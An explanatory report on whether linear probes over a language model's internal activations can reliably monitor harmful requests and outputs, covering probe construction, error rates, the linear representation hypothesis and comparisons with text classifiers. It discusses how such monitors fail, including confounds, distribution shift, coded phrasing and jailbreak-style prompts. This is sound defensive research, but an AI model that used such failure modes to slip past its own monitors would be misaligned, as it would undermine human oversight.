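# Are linear representations of concepts faithful enough to monitor language model outputs?

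## What does a linear monitor do, and what must be true for it to work?

A linear monitor is a detector that runs alongside a large language model. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers. The monitor multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm when the total is high. Developers build these monitors to detect requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, deception by the model, and other things they want to stop or inspect.

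Linear monitors are the simplest white-box monitors, detectors that use the model's internal computation. The usual alternative is a text monitor, generally a second language model that is given only the prompt and the output. A linear monitor adds almost no computation because it reuses numbers that the monitored model computes anyway, whereas a text monitor has to do all its own computation.

### Tokens, layers and activations

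A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the transformer, the standard design, processes these vectors. They pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feedforward block. The attention block gathers information from earlier tokens and adds it to the current token's vector. The feedforward block then transforms that vector without using the other tokens' vectors and adds the result back. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws the next token from those probabilities.

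The running vector for each token is called the residual stream, a term from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier layers have added. Information stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer, and most probes use activations from the residual stream.

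The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, so a text of 1,000 tokens yields about 131 million numbers over all layers. A probe at a single layer uses only 4,096 of them per token. Models of this kind process text from left to right, so an activation can hold information only about its own token and the ones before it, and only the last position has access to the whole input.

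Two observations by Elhage and colleagues explain why a weighted sum is a reasonable way to look for a concept in these vectors. First, every layer takes its input from the residual stream through weighted sums, so a linear probe performs the same kind of operation as the model's own parts. Second, rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect a single entry, such as the seventeenth, to mean anything by itself. If a concept has a simple location, it is more likely to be a direction, meaning a particular mixture of all the entries.

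### Building a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as a general tool, working with image classifiers. They compared probes to thermometers, since a probe measures how well a linear classifier can separate the classes at some layer without affecting the model. (Similar work on word vectors dates from 2015, according to Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*.)

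Building a linear monitor starts with labeled texts. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted to find conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, so they had GPT-4o write high-stakes and low-stakes examples. In their first attempts, the label could be guessed from particular words. So they had GPT-4o invent situations first and then write messages about them in varied tones, lengths, languages and styles. They discarded texts with middling stakes or uncertain labels, and used a word-counting classifier to remove texts dominated by a telltale word such as "minor".

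The developer then runs every text through the model and records the activations at a chosen layer. McKenzie and colleagues compared layers on held-out data and chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

Then comes the fitting. A linear probe gives an activation x the score

z = w·x + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each entry of x, and b is a constant. The weight vector w is the probe's direction. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. Logistic regression searches for the w and b that make this number high on harmful examples and low on harmless ones. For each harmful example it pays a penalty of −log σ(z), for each harmless one −log(1 − σ(z)), and it minimises the average. With 4,096 numbers per activation it has 4,097 values to learn.

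A second method computes the direction without a search. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, average the activations of each class and take the difference between the two averages as the direction.

A example with two-dimensional activations shows how this works. Suppose three harmful texts have the activations (3, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 3), which average (3, 2), and three harmless texts have (1, 1), (0, 2) and (−1, 0), which average (0, 1). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives w = (3, 1). Setting b = −6 makes the score zero halfway between the two averages.

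| Text | Activation | Score z = 3x₁ + x₂ − 6 | σ(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (3, 1) | 4 | 0.98 |
| Harmful B | (4, 2) | 8 | over 0.99 |
| Harmful C | (2, 3) | 3 | 0.95 |
| Harmless D | (1, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Harmless E | (0, 2) | −4 | 0.02 |
| Harmless F | (−1, 0) | −9 | under 0.01 |

The line 3x₁ + x₂ = 6 separates the two classes. Moving along this line doesn't change the score, so (2, 0) and (1, 3) both score zero, even if they represent very different texts.

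Logistic regression finds a different direction in the same six points. Marks and Tegmark point out that when a line can separate the classes perfectly, logistic regression converges on the line with the widest margin to the nearest points. Here that line is 2x₁ + x₂ = 5, with the direction (2, 1). Both probes classify all six texts correctly, but they disagree about a new text at (3, −2). The difference-of-averages probe gives it a score of +1 and the logistic regression probe gives it −1, and the six training points don't determine which is right. Marks and Tegmark found the two methods about equally accurate on true and false statements, but the directions from the difference of averages had more influence on the model's output.

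The last step is to compare the sigmoid's output with a threshold. A new text at (2, 1) scores 1 on the first probe, and σ(1) is 0.73, so a threshold of 0.5 raises an alarm and a threshold of 0.9 does not. The sigmoid's output is often not a reliable probability, and developers choose the threshold by testing its effects on data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes a text-based safeguard at Anthropic, chose thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms below fixed limits on several sets of ordinary conversations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, minimised a weighted sum of errors. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity.

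### Error rates and rare harms

A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate, so a pair of error rates describes a monitor at only one threshold.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a monitor's performance across all threshold settings. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the table above, every harmful text scores above every harmless one, so the AUROC is 1. If we add a fourth harmful text at (1, 0), with a score of −3, there are twelve pairs of a harmful and a harmless text. The new text scores below harmless text D, so eleven of the twelve pairs are in the right order and the AUROC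 falls to 0.92.

Two monitors with the same AUROC can differ greatly in usefulness at low false positive rates. For example, one monitor might score 95% of harmful cases above all harmless ones and the other 5% below them all. Its AUROC is 0.95, and it can catch 95% of harmful cases with no false positives. Another might score 5% of harmless cases above all harmful ones and the other 95% below them all. Its AUROC is also 0.95, but it catches no harmful cases at any false positive rate below 5%.

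Real monitors have to work at low false positive rates, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, consider ordinary AUROC an unreliable guide to performance there. They instead calculate AUROC with the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, report an average AUROC above 0.91, yet their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate.

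A monitor needs a low false positive rate because harm is rare. Suppose a million exchanges pass through a monitor and 100 of them are harmful. If the monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones, it raises 95 true alarms. The false positive rate applies to the other 999,900 exchanges, so even a low rate can produce more false alarms than true ones.

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
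|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.38% | 95 | about 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

Catching more of the harmful exchanges would hardly help. Even if a monitor caught all 100 at a 1% false positive rate, one in a hundred of its alarms would be correct.

The 95% and the 100 harmful exchanges are invented, but two of the false positive rates are similar to rates reported for real systems. *Constitutional Classifiers* found that its safeguard raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. That system combines a linear probe with a text classifier, so the rate is not the probe's alone.

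Most research datasets are too small to measure rates this low. The largest test set of McKenzie and colleagues has 2,984 texts, half of them harmless, so a monitor with a false positive rate of 0.05% would be expected to wrongly flag less than one text.

### What the monitor sees and what an alarm sets off

How accurate a monitor must be depends on what happens after it raises an alarm. If the monitor blocks the answer, each false positive denies an answer to a user who asked for nothing wrong. If it passes the case to a second monitor that uses more computation, an arrangement called a cascade, a false positive only adds some computation. In a cascade that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built from two text classifiers, the first sent about 10% of traffic to the second. Blocking at that rate would refuse 100,000 of the million exchanges above, which no company would accept. That rate was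 acceptable for screening, and together with other improvements the cascade cut the safeguard's computation by a factor of 5.4.

A first screen needs a low false negative rate above all, because in the simplest cascade the system treats whatever the first stage lets through as harmless, so the second stage cannot correct a miss. An automatic blocker needs a low false positive rate as well. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither their probes nor most of the text monitors they tested could be used alone where false positives directly affect users, but that probes could serve as a first filter.

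Monitors also differ in the text they cover. A prompt monitor classifies the request before the model answers, an output monitor classifies the answer, and an exchange monitor classifies the two together. Kramár and colleagues studied prompts only. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did the same, partly because prompts make up the vast majority of the tokens a model processes. The exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* assesses the prompt first, then continually assesses the answer alongside the prompt as the model writes it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* illustrates the advantage of classifying both together with an answer about how to use "food flavorings", which looks harmless without the prompt that uses the phrase as code for chemical reagents.

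This distinction is less sharp for probes than for text monitors, because attention can carry information from the prompt into the activations of the answer tokens that a probe scores. But a prompt's activations cannot contain an answer that does not exist yet, so a good result on prompts is only indirect evidence that a probe can monitor outputs.

### Faithfulness and its four conditions

A monitor is faithful when its score depends on the concept it is named for, in the conditions where it is used. High accuracy on a test set does not guarantee this. McKenzie and colleagues gave their probe a message from someone who had fetched a food delivery through the emergency exit doors and wondered whether that was wrong. The probe classified the message as high-stakes, but switched to low-stakes when they deleted the word "emergency", so its score for that message depended more on the word than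 on the stakes.

Faithfulness in this sense does not require that the model use the concept. Belinkov stresses that a successful probe shows that activations correlate with a property, not that the property affects the model's predictions. This is a serious problem for explaining the model but a smaller one for monitoring it, because information that the model computes but never uses can still correlate reliably with harm.

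Four things have to hold for a linear monitor to be faithful and useful, and each can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

The first condition is linear readability, meaning that some weighted sum of the activation's entries must separate cases with the concept from cases without it. This can fail even in two dimensions. If harmful texts are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and harmless ones are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), no linear probe can separate them. The weighted sums within each pair are opposites, so both harmful texts score positive only if the probe's constant term b is positive, while both harmless texts score negative only if b is negative.

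With thousands of dimensions, a probe with 4,097 adjustable values can almost always separate 4,000 texts perfectly, even if the labels are random. Only a test on new texts can show whether the probe has found a real pattern. Success on that test still applies only to the setting tested. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, location in the model, definition of the concept and dataset.

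The monitor has to track the concept itself and not a confound, a property that accompanies the concept in the training data. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between the truth of a sentence and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it. The correlation was 0.85 for sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and −0.63 for the same sentences with "not" added, because "France" is also the model's most likely ending for "The city of Paris is not in". A probe trained only on the plain sentences could learn to detect probable text instead of truth and still do well on every test that uses the same kind of sentence. Detecting this error would require testing the probe on negated sentences too.

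The direction must also keep its meaning when topics, formats and lengths differ from those in the training data (a distribution shift) or when the developer updates the model. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separate along one direction, and statements of the form "x is smaller than y" separate along the opposite one. A probe trained on the first kind would tend to label true statements of the second kind as false, and false ones as true. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, both kinds separate along a common direction. They suggest that the opposite directions in the smaller model come from a feature that correlates positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in the other, which would make this a confound too. Confounds often become visible only when the data change, so a failure under distribution shift is not enough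 to tell which of the two conditions was violated.

Finally, the monitor needs a sound rule for combining the scores of single tokens into one score for the whole text, a step called aggregation. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, of which 20 are harmful and score +5, while the rest score −5. The average is −4.8, almost the same as if every token had scored −5. The maximum is +5, which catches the harm, but under this rule a single wrongly high score is enough to flag a harmless text. If one harmless token in 10,000 happens to score high, the rule will flag almost 10% of harmless 1,000-token texts.

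## Are concepts encoded as directions?

The linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks encode concepts as directions, became popular with the study of word vectors. In 2013, researchers found that subtracting the vector for "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if such pairs differed along a single gender direction. Later tests were less favourable. Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

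They also counted the papers that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", and found five by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. These papers use the phrase for several claims, and a monitor depends on only one of those claims.

### Strong, weak and causal forms

The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode all the features they use as directions, while the weak form holds that they encode some features this way. A single feature encoded some other way would refute the strong form, but no such counterexample can refute the weak form, because it allows for exceptions.

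The causal form comes from a 2023 paper by Park, Choe and Veitch. It starts from pairs of words that differ in a single concept, such as "king" and "queen", and Lee and colleagues divide it into three claims:

- Subspace: the differences within all pairs for a concept lie in one shared subspace, in the simplest case a line.
- Measurement: a linear probe can measure the concept.
- Intervention: adding a vector to the activation changes the concept in the model's output.

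*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates the last claim and also requires that adding the vector leave the probabilities of other concepts unchanged. For example, a vector that changes "king" to "queen" shouldn't also change the language from English to French.

Park and colleagues proved that the three claims fit together under a suitable inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. They could choose this rule because the model's predictions don't determine it. A prediction depends only on the dot products between the context vector and the vectors for possible next tokens. Doubling the first entry of every token vector and halving the first entry of every context vector leaves these products unchanged but changes the angles between vectors. Park and colleagues chose a rule that makes concepts that can vary independently, such as gender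 and language, perpendicular. Lee and colleagues point out that later work weakened this evidence, since even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in spaces with thousands of dimensions.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. For example, stretching the activation space can change the angle between two directions, so a claim that they are perpendicular may be true before the stretch and false after it. But stretching can't affect whether a linear probe can separate two classes, because the probe's weights can shrink wherever the activations grow.

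A monitor only needs to read a concept from a model's activations, which can work even where changing the activations to control behaviour works badly. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested vectors that developers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The vectors worked on average, but for many behaviours they had little effect on some questions or the opposite of the intended effect. They were more reliable when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. Braun also found that seven styles of training prompt produced different vectors for the same behaviour that worked about equally well, so a concept need not have a single direction that every method will find.

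### The evidence for linear encoding

An early test of the linear representation hypothesis used a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game in which two players place discs and flip each other's discs. The model was given only lists of moves. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that nonlinear probes recovered the board position from the model's activations much better than linear probes did, which looked like evidence against the hypothesis.

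In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then relabeled each square as holding a disc of the player about to move, a disc of the opponent, or nothing, instead of as black, white or empty.

| Probe | Lowest accuracy at any layer | Highest accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
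| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

For comparison, always guessing the most common state of a square at that point in the game gives 61.8%.

Linear probes have trouble telling black discs from white because the player to move alternates, so "mine" means black on odd turns and white on even turns. Suppose one axis records whether a disc is mine (+1) or yours (−1), and another whether the turn is odd (+1) or even (−1). The black discs are then at two opposite corners of a square and the white discs at the other two, the arrangement from the previous section that no linear probe can separate. The 75% accuracy probably depends little on detecting colour. On average over a game, about half of the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised the empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest would score almost as well.

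Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model uses these directions. They changed the colour of a disc in the model's internal board by adding the "mine" or "yours" vector to the residual stream, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the change and 0.10 with it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports accuracies of 90.8% to 99.5% with the same labels. It explains that finding legal moves only requires knowing which discs are one's own, so the model does not have to track absolute colours.

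This result is only partly reassuring for monitoring. A linear probe may fail because of the label chosen for it. Nanda and colleagues could choose whichever label suited the model, but the developer of a monitor has to detect what a safety policy prohibits. If the policy's category corresponds to "black" where the model encodes "mine", a linear probe will fail even though the model has all the necessary information.

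In language models, researchers have found linear representations of many concepts that are closer to those a monitor needs. Lee and colleagues list sentiment in film reviews, political perspective, refusal, sycophancy, hallucination and truthfulness, among others. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work on versions of a model saved during training, in which concepts related to trustworthiness became linearly separable early on. However, Park and colleagues did not find a direction in LLaMA-2-7B for the relation between a part and its whole, though they did find directions for gender, plurality and the relation between a country and its capital.

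### Circles, spirals and magnitudes

Not every concept is encoded as a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months around another. The circle can't be split into two simpler features the way a location can be split into latitude and longitude, because a day's position on one axis carries information about its position on the other.

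To see whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues asked questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. The researchers then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly, so a model can encode something clearly without being able to use it for a given task.

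*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, a spiral that advances along an axis as it turns. The models add two numbers by combining their positions on the helix. A linear probe could read a number's rough size from its position along the axis, but representing its position around the axis takes at least two dimensions.

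A more radical counterexample comes from recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a single vector after each. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) trained such networks to memorise and repeat a sequence. The smallest ones, with vectors of 48 or 64 numbers, stored the token at each position at a different order of magnitude, so no direction isolates a single position. This is weak evidence about language models, which are transformers and much larger. The recurrent networks with 128 or more numbers per vector also stored each position in its own linear subspace.

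### What a linear probe can read from a circle

A linear probe may still detect a concept that has no single direction. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are "linear" in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, though not a one-dimensional one.

Suppose the seven days lie on a circle of radius 1, about 51 degrees apart, and a probe reads only the plane of this circle. The probe can detect weekends if its direction points halfway between Saturday and Sunday. A day's score is the cosine of its angle from that direction, so Saturday and Sunday score 0.90, Friday and Monday score 0.22, and the other three days score below zero. A threshold of 0.5 separates the weekend from the rest.

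The same method can separate any run of consecutive days from the other days, including a single day, but it can't separate Tuesday and Friday from the rest. A line that did so would have the whole segment from Tuesday to Friday on its alarm side and the whole segment from Wednesday to Sunday on the other side. But these segments cross, and the crossing point can't be on both sides. Of the 126 ways to choose some but not all of the seven days, only 42 are consecutive runs, so a linear probe in this plane can detect a third of the possible sets.

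This limit applies only to a probe confined to the plane. Seven points spread over six or more dimensions can be arranged so that a linear probe could pick out any set of them, and Engels and colleagues note that other parts of an activation may hold the same information as the circle. Even within the plane, a developer can simply train one probe for Tuesday and another for Friday, and raise an alarm if either score is high. A developer whose definition of harm covers unrelated things, such as malware and nerve agents, could likewise train a probe for each. A single nonlinear probe could also work.

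Even when a concept has its own direction, a different direction may detect it better. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes a feature's representation vector, which the model adds to the activation when the feature is present, from its probe vector, which is used to read the feature from the activation.

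They illustrate the difference with features for "cat" and "happy". Suppose the model adds (1, 0) for a text about cats and (1, 1) for a happy text. The four combinations of the two features then have these activations:

| Text | Activation | Score with direction (1, 0) | Score with direction (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Happy, no cat | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Cat, not happy | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
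| Happy cat | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |

Projecting activations onto the representation vector (1, 0) gives a happy text without a cat the same score as an unhappy text with one. The probe vector (1, −1) cancels the effect of happiness and detects cats perfectly. If the four kinds of text are equally common, the difference between the average activations of texts with and without cats is (1, 0), the worse of the two directions for a monitor. Garg and colleagues prove that a feature's representation and probe vectors can be almost perpendicular.

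### How many concepts fit

Language models presumably need to represent far more concepts than the few thousand numbers in an activation. They can do so only if the concepts' vectors overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a probe for one concept also responds slightly to others.

Garg and colleagues calculate how many dimensions a model needs to store m features and recover each one from the activation, when at most k are present at once. They assume that the activation is a sum of representation vectors. The results below omit constant factors.

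| Method of reading | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear | k · log(m/k) are enough |
| Linear | k² · log m are enough, and at least (k²/log k) · log(m/k) are necessary |

For both linear and nonlinear reading, the number of dimensions needed grows only logarithmically with the number of stored features, m, so squaring m at most roughly doubles it. The number of features present at once, k, matters much more. Doubling k roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed for nonlinear reading and roughly quadruples it for linear reading.

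The square arises because a linear probe adds up the interference from all the features that are present. If there are k of them, each may contribute only about 1/k of the error the probe can tolerate. The typical overlap between random vectors is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions, so making it k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions. A nonlinear method can work with fewer dimensions by searching for the simplest combination of features that would produce the whole activation.

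The formulas in their proof imply that, among a million random vectors with 4,096 entries each, there is about a 99% chance that every pair overlaps by less than one eighth. If at most four features are present at once, the total interference then stays below one half, so a threshold of one half classifies every feature correctly. For five features, the same calculation gives no guarantee. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which all the interference pushes a score in the same direction. Usually much of it would cancel out.

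Garg and colleagues prove that the lower limit also applies to yes-or-no classification with a threshold. The limit still holds if the classifier adds a constant and applies an increasing function such as the sigmoid, so it covers the probes described in the previous section. But the limit is for reading all m features, while a monitor has to read only one or a few. A model could give one concept its own dimension and crowd the rest together, so the result doesn't imply that a particular harmful concept is hard to read linearly. Interference should be worst in texts that combine many topics, so it makes sense to test a monitor on them.

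### Why linearity might arise

A language model's last step gives one reason to expect directions. The model multiplies its final activation x by a vector u for each token in the vocabulary, and then converts the products into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the product. For any two tokens, this gives

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = x · (u_queen − u_king)

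The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the entries of x, like the score of a linear probe. So at the last layer, the log-odds of one word over another are always linear in the activation. A linear probe can read a concept there to the extent that the concept determines these log-odds.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) shows theoretically that training a model to predict the next token with softmax encourages linear representations. This happens either because of a condition on word frequencies or because gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

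These proofs cover only the last layer. A middle layer's activation passes through many more attention and feedforward blocks before the output, and these blocks aren't linear, so the equation above doesn't apply to it. Yet many monitors, including the probe of McKenzie and colleagues, read middle layers.

The experimental evidence for linearity is strongest in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite a study of refusal, sycophancy, truthfulness and other traits in which linear probes worked best at layer 15 of 28. Most of the nonlinear representations in their survey were found at the last layer, and they call this mismatch an open problem. Nanda and colleagues suggest that linear features may be convenient because each neuron can extract the relevant ones by simple multiplication. That reasoning would apply to middle layers too, but nobody has turned it into a proof, so a developer who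 probes a middle layer has to rely on experiments.

### Rare concepts

If models learn directions from frequent examples, they may lack good ones for the rare and dangerous subjects that a monitor most needs to detect. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied facts such as the capital of a country or the chief executive of a company. For each relation, they built a linear map from the model's activation for the subject ("France") to its activation for the answer ("Paris"). They used the map to edit the subject's activation and counted how often this changed the model's answer to the intended one.

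The success rate of these edits rose with the number of times the subject and answer appeared together in the training data, with a correlation of 0.82. It exceeded 90% once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. This held whether the model reached that number early or late in training.

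The rare relations have a weak linear representation, although Lee and colleagues summarise them as cases where none was found. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, while edits with the linear map succeeded 44% of the time. This is worrying for monitoring because it means a model can recall a relation accurately without encoding it in a cleanly linear way.

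There are two reasons not to apply the result directly to harmful concepts. First, Merullo and colleagues tested maps from subjects to answers, which have to be right for every subject, while a monitor only has to separate two classes. Second, a request can be rare even when the concepts that make it dangerous are common. A model may have seen few texts about a particular nerve agent but many about poisons, weapons and killing, and a probe could detect the request through those concepts. However, it might then also flag a history of chemical warfare or miss a request that sounds purely technical. High accuracy averaged over all kinds of harm doesn't show that a probe works on the rare ones, so developers should test those separately.

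### The version a monitor needs

These mixed results support Lee and colleagues' argument from the previous section that a claim of linear representation has to specify its model, layer, concept and dataset. Evidence for one concept doesn't carry over to another, and studies can use the same name for different concepts. One study of "gender" tested whether a model's vectors turn "king" into "queen", while another looked at bias in sentences about nurses. Models also change, so a result may be about a model that nobody uses any more.

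Once these are specified, the claim is true if some linear probe predicts the concept with an average error below a stated limit. A test on new texts can then refute the claim.

A monitor needs this kind of claim about the concept it detects. The strong form, if true, would be more than enough, and the weak form is too vague to support any particular monitor. For McKenzie and colleagues' probe, the relevant claim is that a linear probe at layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B can separate high-stakes from low-stakes conversations in the traffic it will screen. The claim's stated limit on error has to apply to the share of harmful cases missed at a false positive rate the developer can accept, because when harm is rare, even a probe that never raises an alarm has a low average error.

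## How accurate are linear monitors, alone and beside text classifiers?

Linear monitors rank harmful texts above harmless ones almost as well as text monitors do, using a tiny fraction of the compute. Text monitors tend to be more accurate when only a few false alarms are acceptable, and combining the two is usually more accurate than using either alone. Most of the evidence comes from four studies of different models and different kinds of harm. Scores aren't comparable across the studies, but each study also ran text monitors on its own data.

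### Unfamiliar conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes for high-stakes conversations on examples GPT-4o generated, then tested them on six datasets from other sources. Two are medical, and the others include chatbot requests, texts about mental health and conversations in which a model uses software tools. The average AUROC above 0.91 comes from these six datasets, so it measures performance under considerable distribution shift.

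Most of the experiments used an attention probe, which isn't strictly linear. It scores each token with one weighted sum and sets how much that token counts with another. But it did only slightly better than a probe that takes a single weighted sum of the average activation, so a plain linear probe could achieve most of its accuracy.

The competing text monitors had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The researchers fine-tuned some of them, or trained them further, on the same invented examples. They prompted others without further training, comparing the probabilities the model assigned to two possible continuations of a text, one calling it high-stakes and one low-stakes. The probes had a higher average AUROC than the 1-billion-parameter models, the prompted Llama-3.1-8B and both versions of Gemma-3-12B. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the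 prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters tended to beat the probes.

At a 1% false positive rate, the prompted Llama-3.1-8B caught more high-stakes cases than the probes did, even though its AUROC was lower. The best text monitor caught 55%, compared with 43% for the best probe.

Real traffic is probably harder to classify than these test collections because the researchers removed ambiguous texts from them, as they had from the training data. A deployed monitor has to score such texts too. GPT-4o labeled both the training and the test data, so the probes may have learned to match GPT-4o's labels rather than to detect high stakes more generally. However, human annotators largely agreed with those labels, in some cases more than they agreed with one another.

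The probes improved markedly when McKenzie and colleagues added just 32 texts from the target setting (a test collection's development set) to the training data. With more of these texts, the probes outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers didn't give the fine-tuned text monitors the same extra examples, so it isn't clear which kind of monitor gains more from them.

### The same answers scored both ways

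Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, made a more closely matched comparison, testing monitors on a model's answers rather than on users' prompts. They trained four probes on activations from layer 48 of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 20,000 prompts with answers, half of them unsafe. They fine-tuned one text monitor, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same number of examples from the same source, and used another, Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, as released.

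The test used 829 answers that Qwen2.5-32B wrote to prompts designed to get around its safety training. Of these, 346 were harmful. Each pair of percentages in the table below gives the share of harmful answers caught, then the share of harmless answers flagged. The rolling probe averages the scores in every 16-token window and takes the highest average.

| Monitor | AUROC | Threshold aimed at 1% false positives | Threshold aimed at 5% |
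|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average activation | 0.982 | 89.6% / 3.9% | 98.6% / 19.0% |
| Probe, last token | 0.972 | 73.7% / 2.5% | 95.4% / 10.4% |
| Probe, rolling | 0.971 | 92.8% / 6.8% | 96.2% / 12.2% |
| Probe, attention | 0.965 | 85.5% / 3.9% | 96.8% / 14.5% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.995 | 92.8% / 0.2% | 98.3% / 6.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 95.1% / 2.1% | 96.8% / 5.6% |

The best probe ranks 1.8% of pairs of harmful and harmless answers in the wrong order, compared with 0.4% for Qwen3Guard, although their AUROCs are close. The fine-tuned text monitor also missed fewer harmful answers than the rolling probe (1.7% versus 7.2%) at a similar false positive rate (6.2% versus 6.8%).

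These false positive rates don't apply to ordinary conversations. The harmless answers in the test also came from prompts meant to elicit harm, but the model refused or gave no usable help. A recipe or a holiday plan might be much easier for a monitor to classify as harmless.

### Thresholds that missed their target

All four probes exceeded the target false positive rate of 1%, and the probe on the average activation reached 3.9%. One reason is that the calibration set, the separate texts on which Guan and colleagues chose the thresholds, contained only 51 harmless answers. Flagging even one of them gives a false positive rate of 2.0%, so no threshold could produce a rate between 0% and 2.0% on that set.

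Suppose the threshold is just above the highest score among the 51. A new harmless answer exceeds the threshold only if it scores highest of the 52. Each of the 52 is equally likely to score highest, so the expected false positive rate is 1/52, or 1.9%. If one of the 51 scores above the threshold, the expected rate is 2/52, or 3.8%. The true rate can differ widely from these averages by chance. Even with the stricter threshold, it would be above 3.9% about 13% of the time, so the probe's result is unremarkable.

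The same reasoning doesn't explain the 19% that this probe reached with a 5% target. If the calibration and test answers were independent draws from the same source, the chance of a result that high would be less than 1%. They weren't fully independent, because the researchers kept answers to the same prompt together when they split the data, so the 51 answers held less information than 51 unrelated ones would have. The text monitors used the same calibration answers and came much closer to the target, which suggests that the probe's scores also varied more than theirs between groups of prompts.

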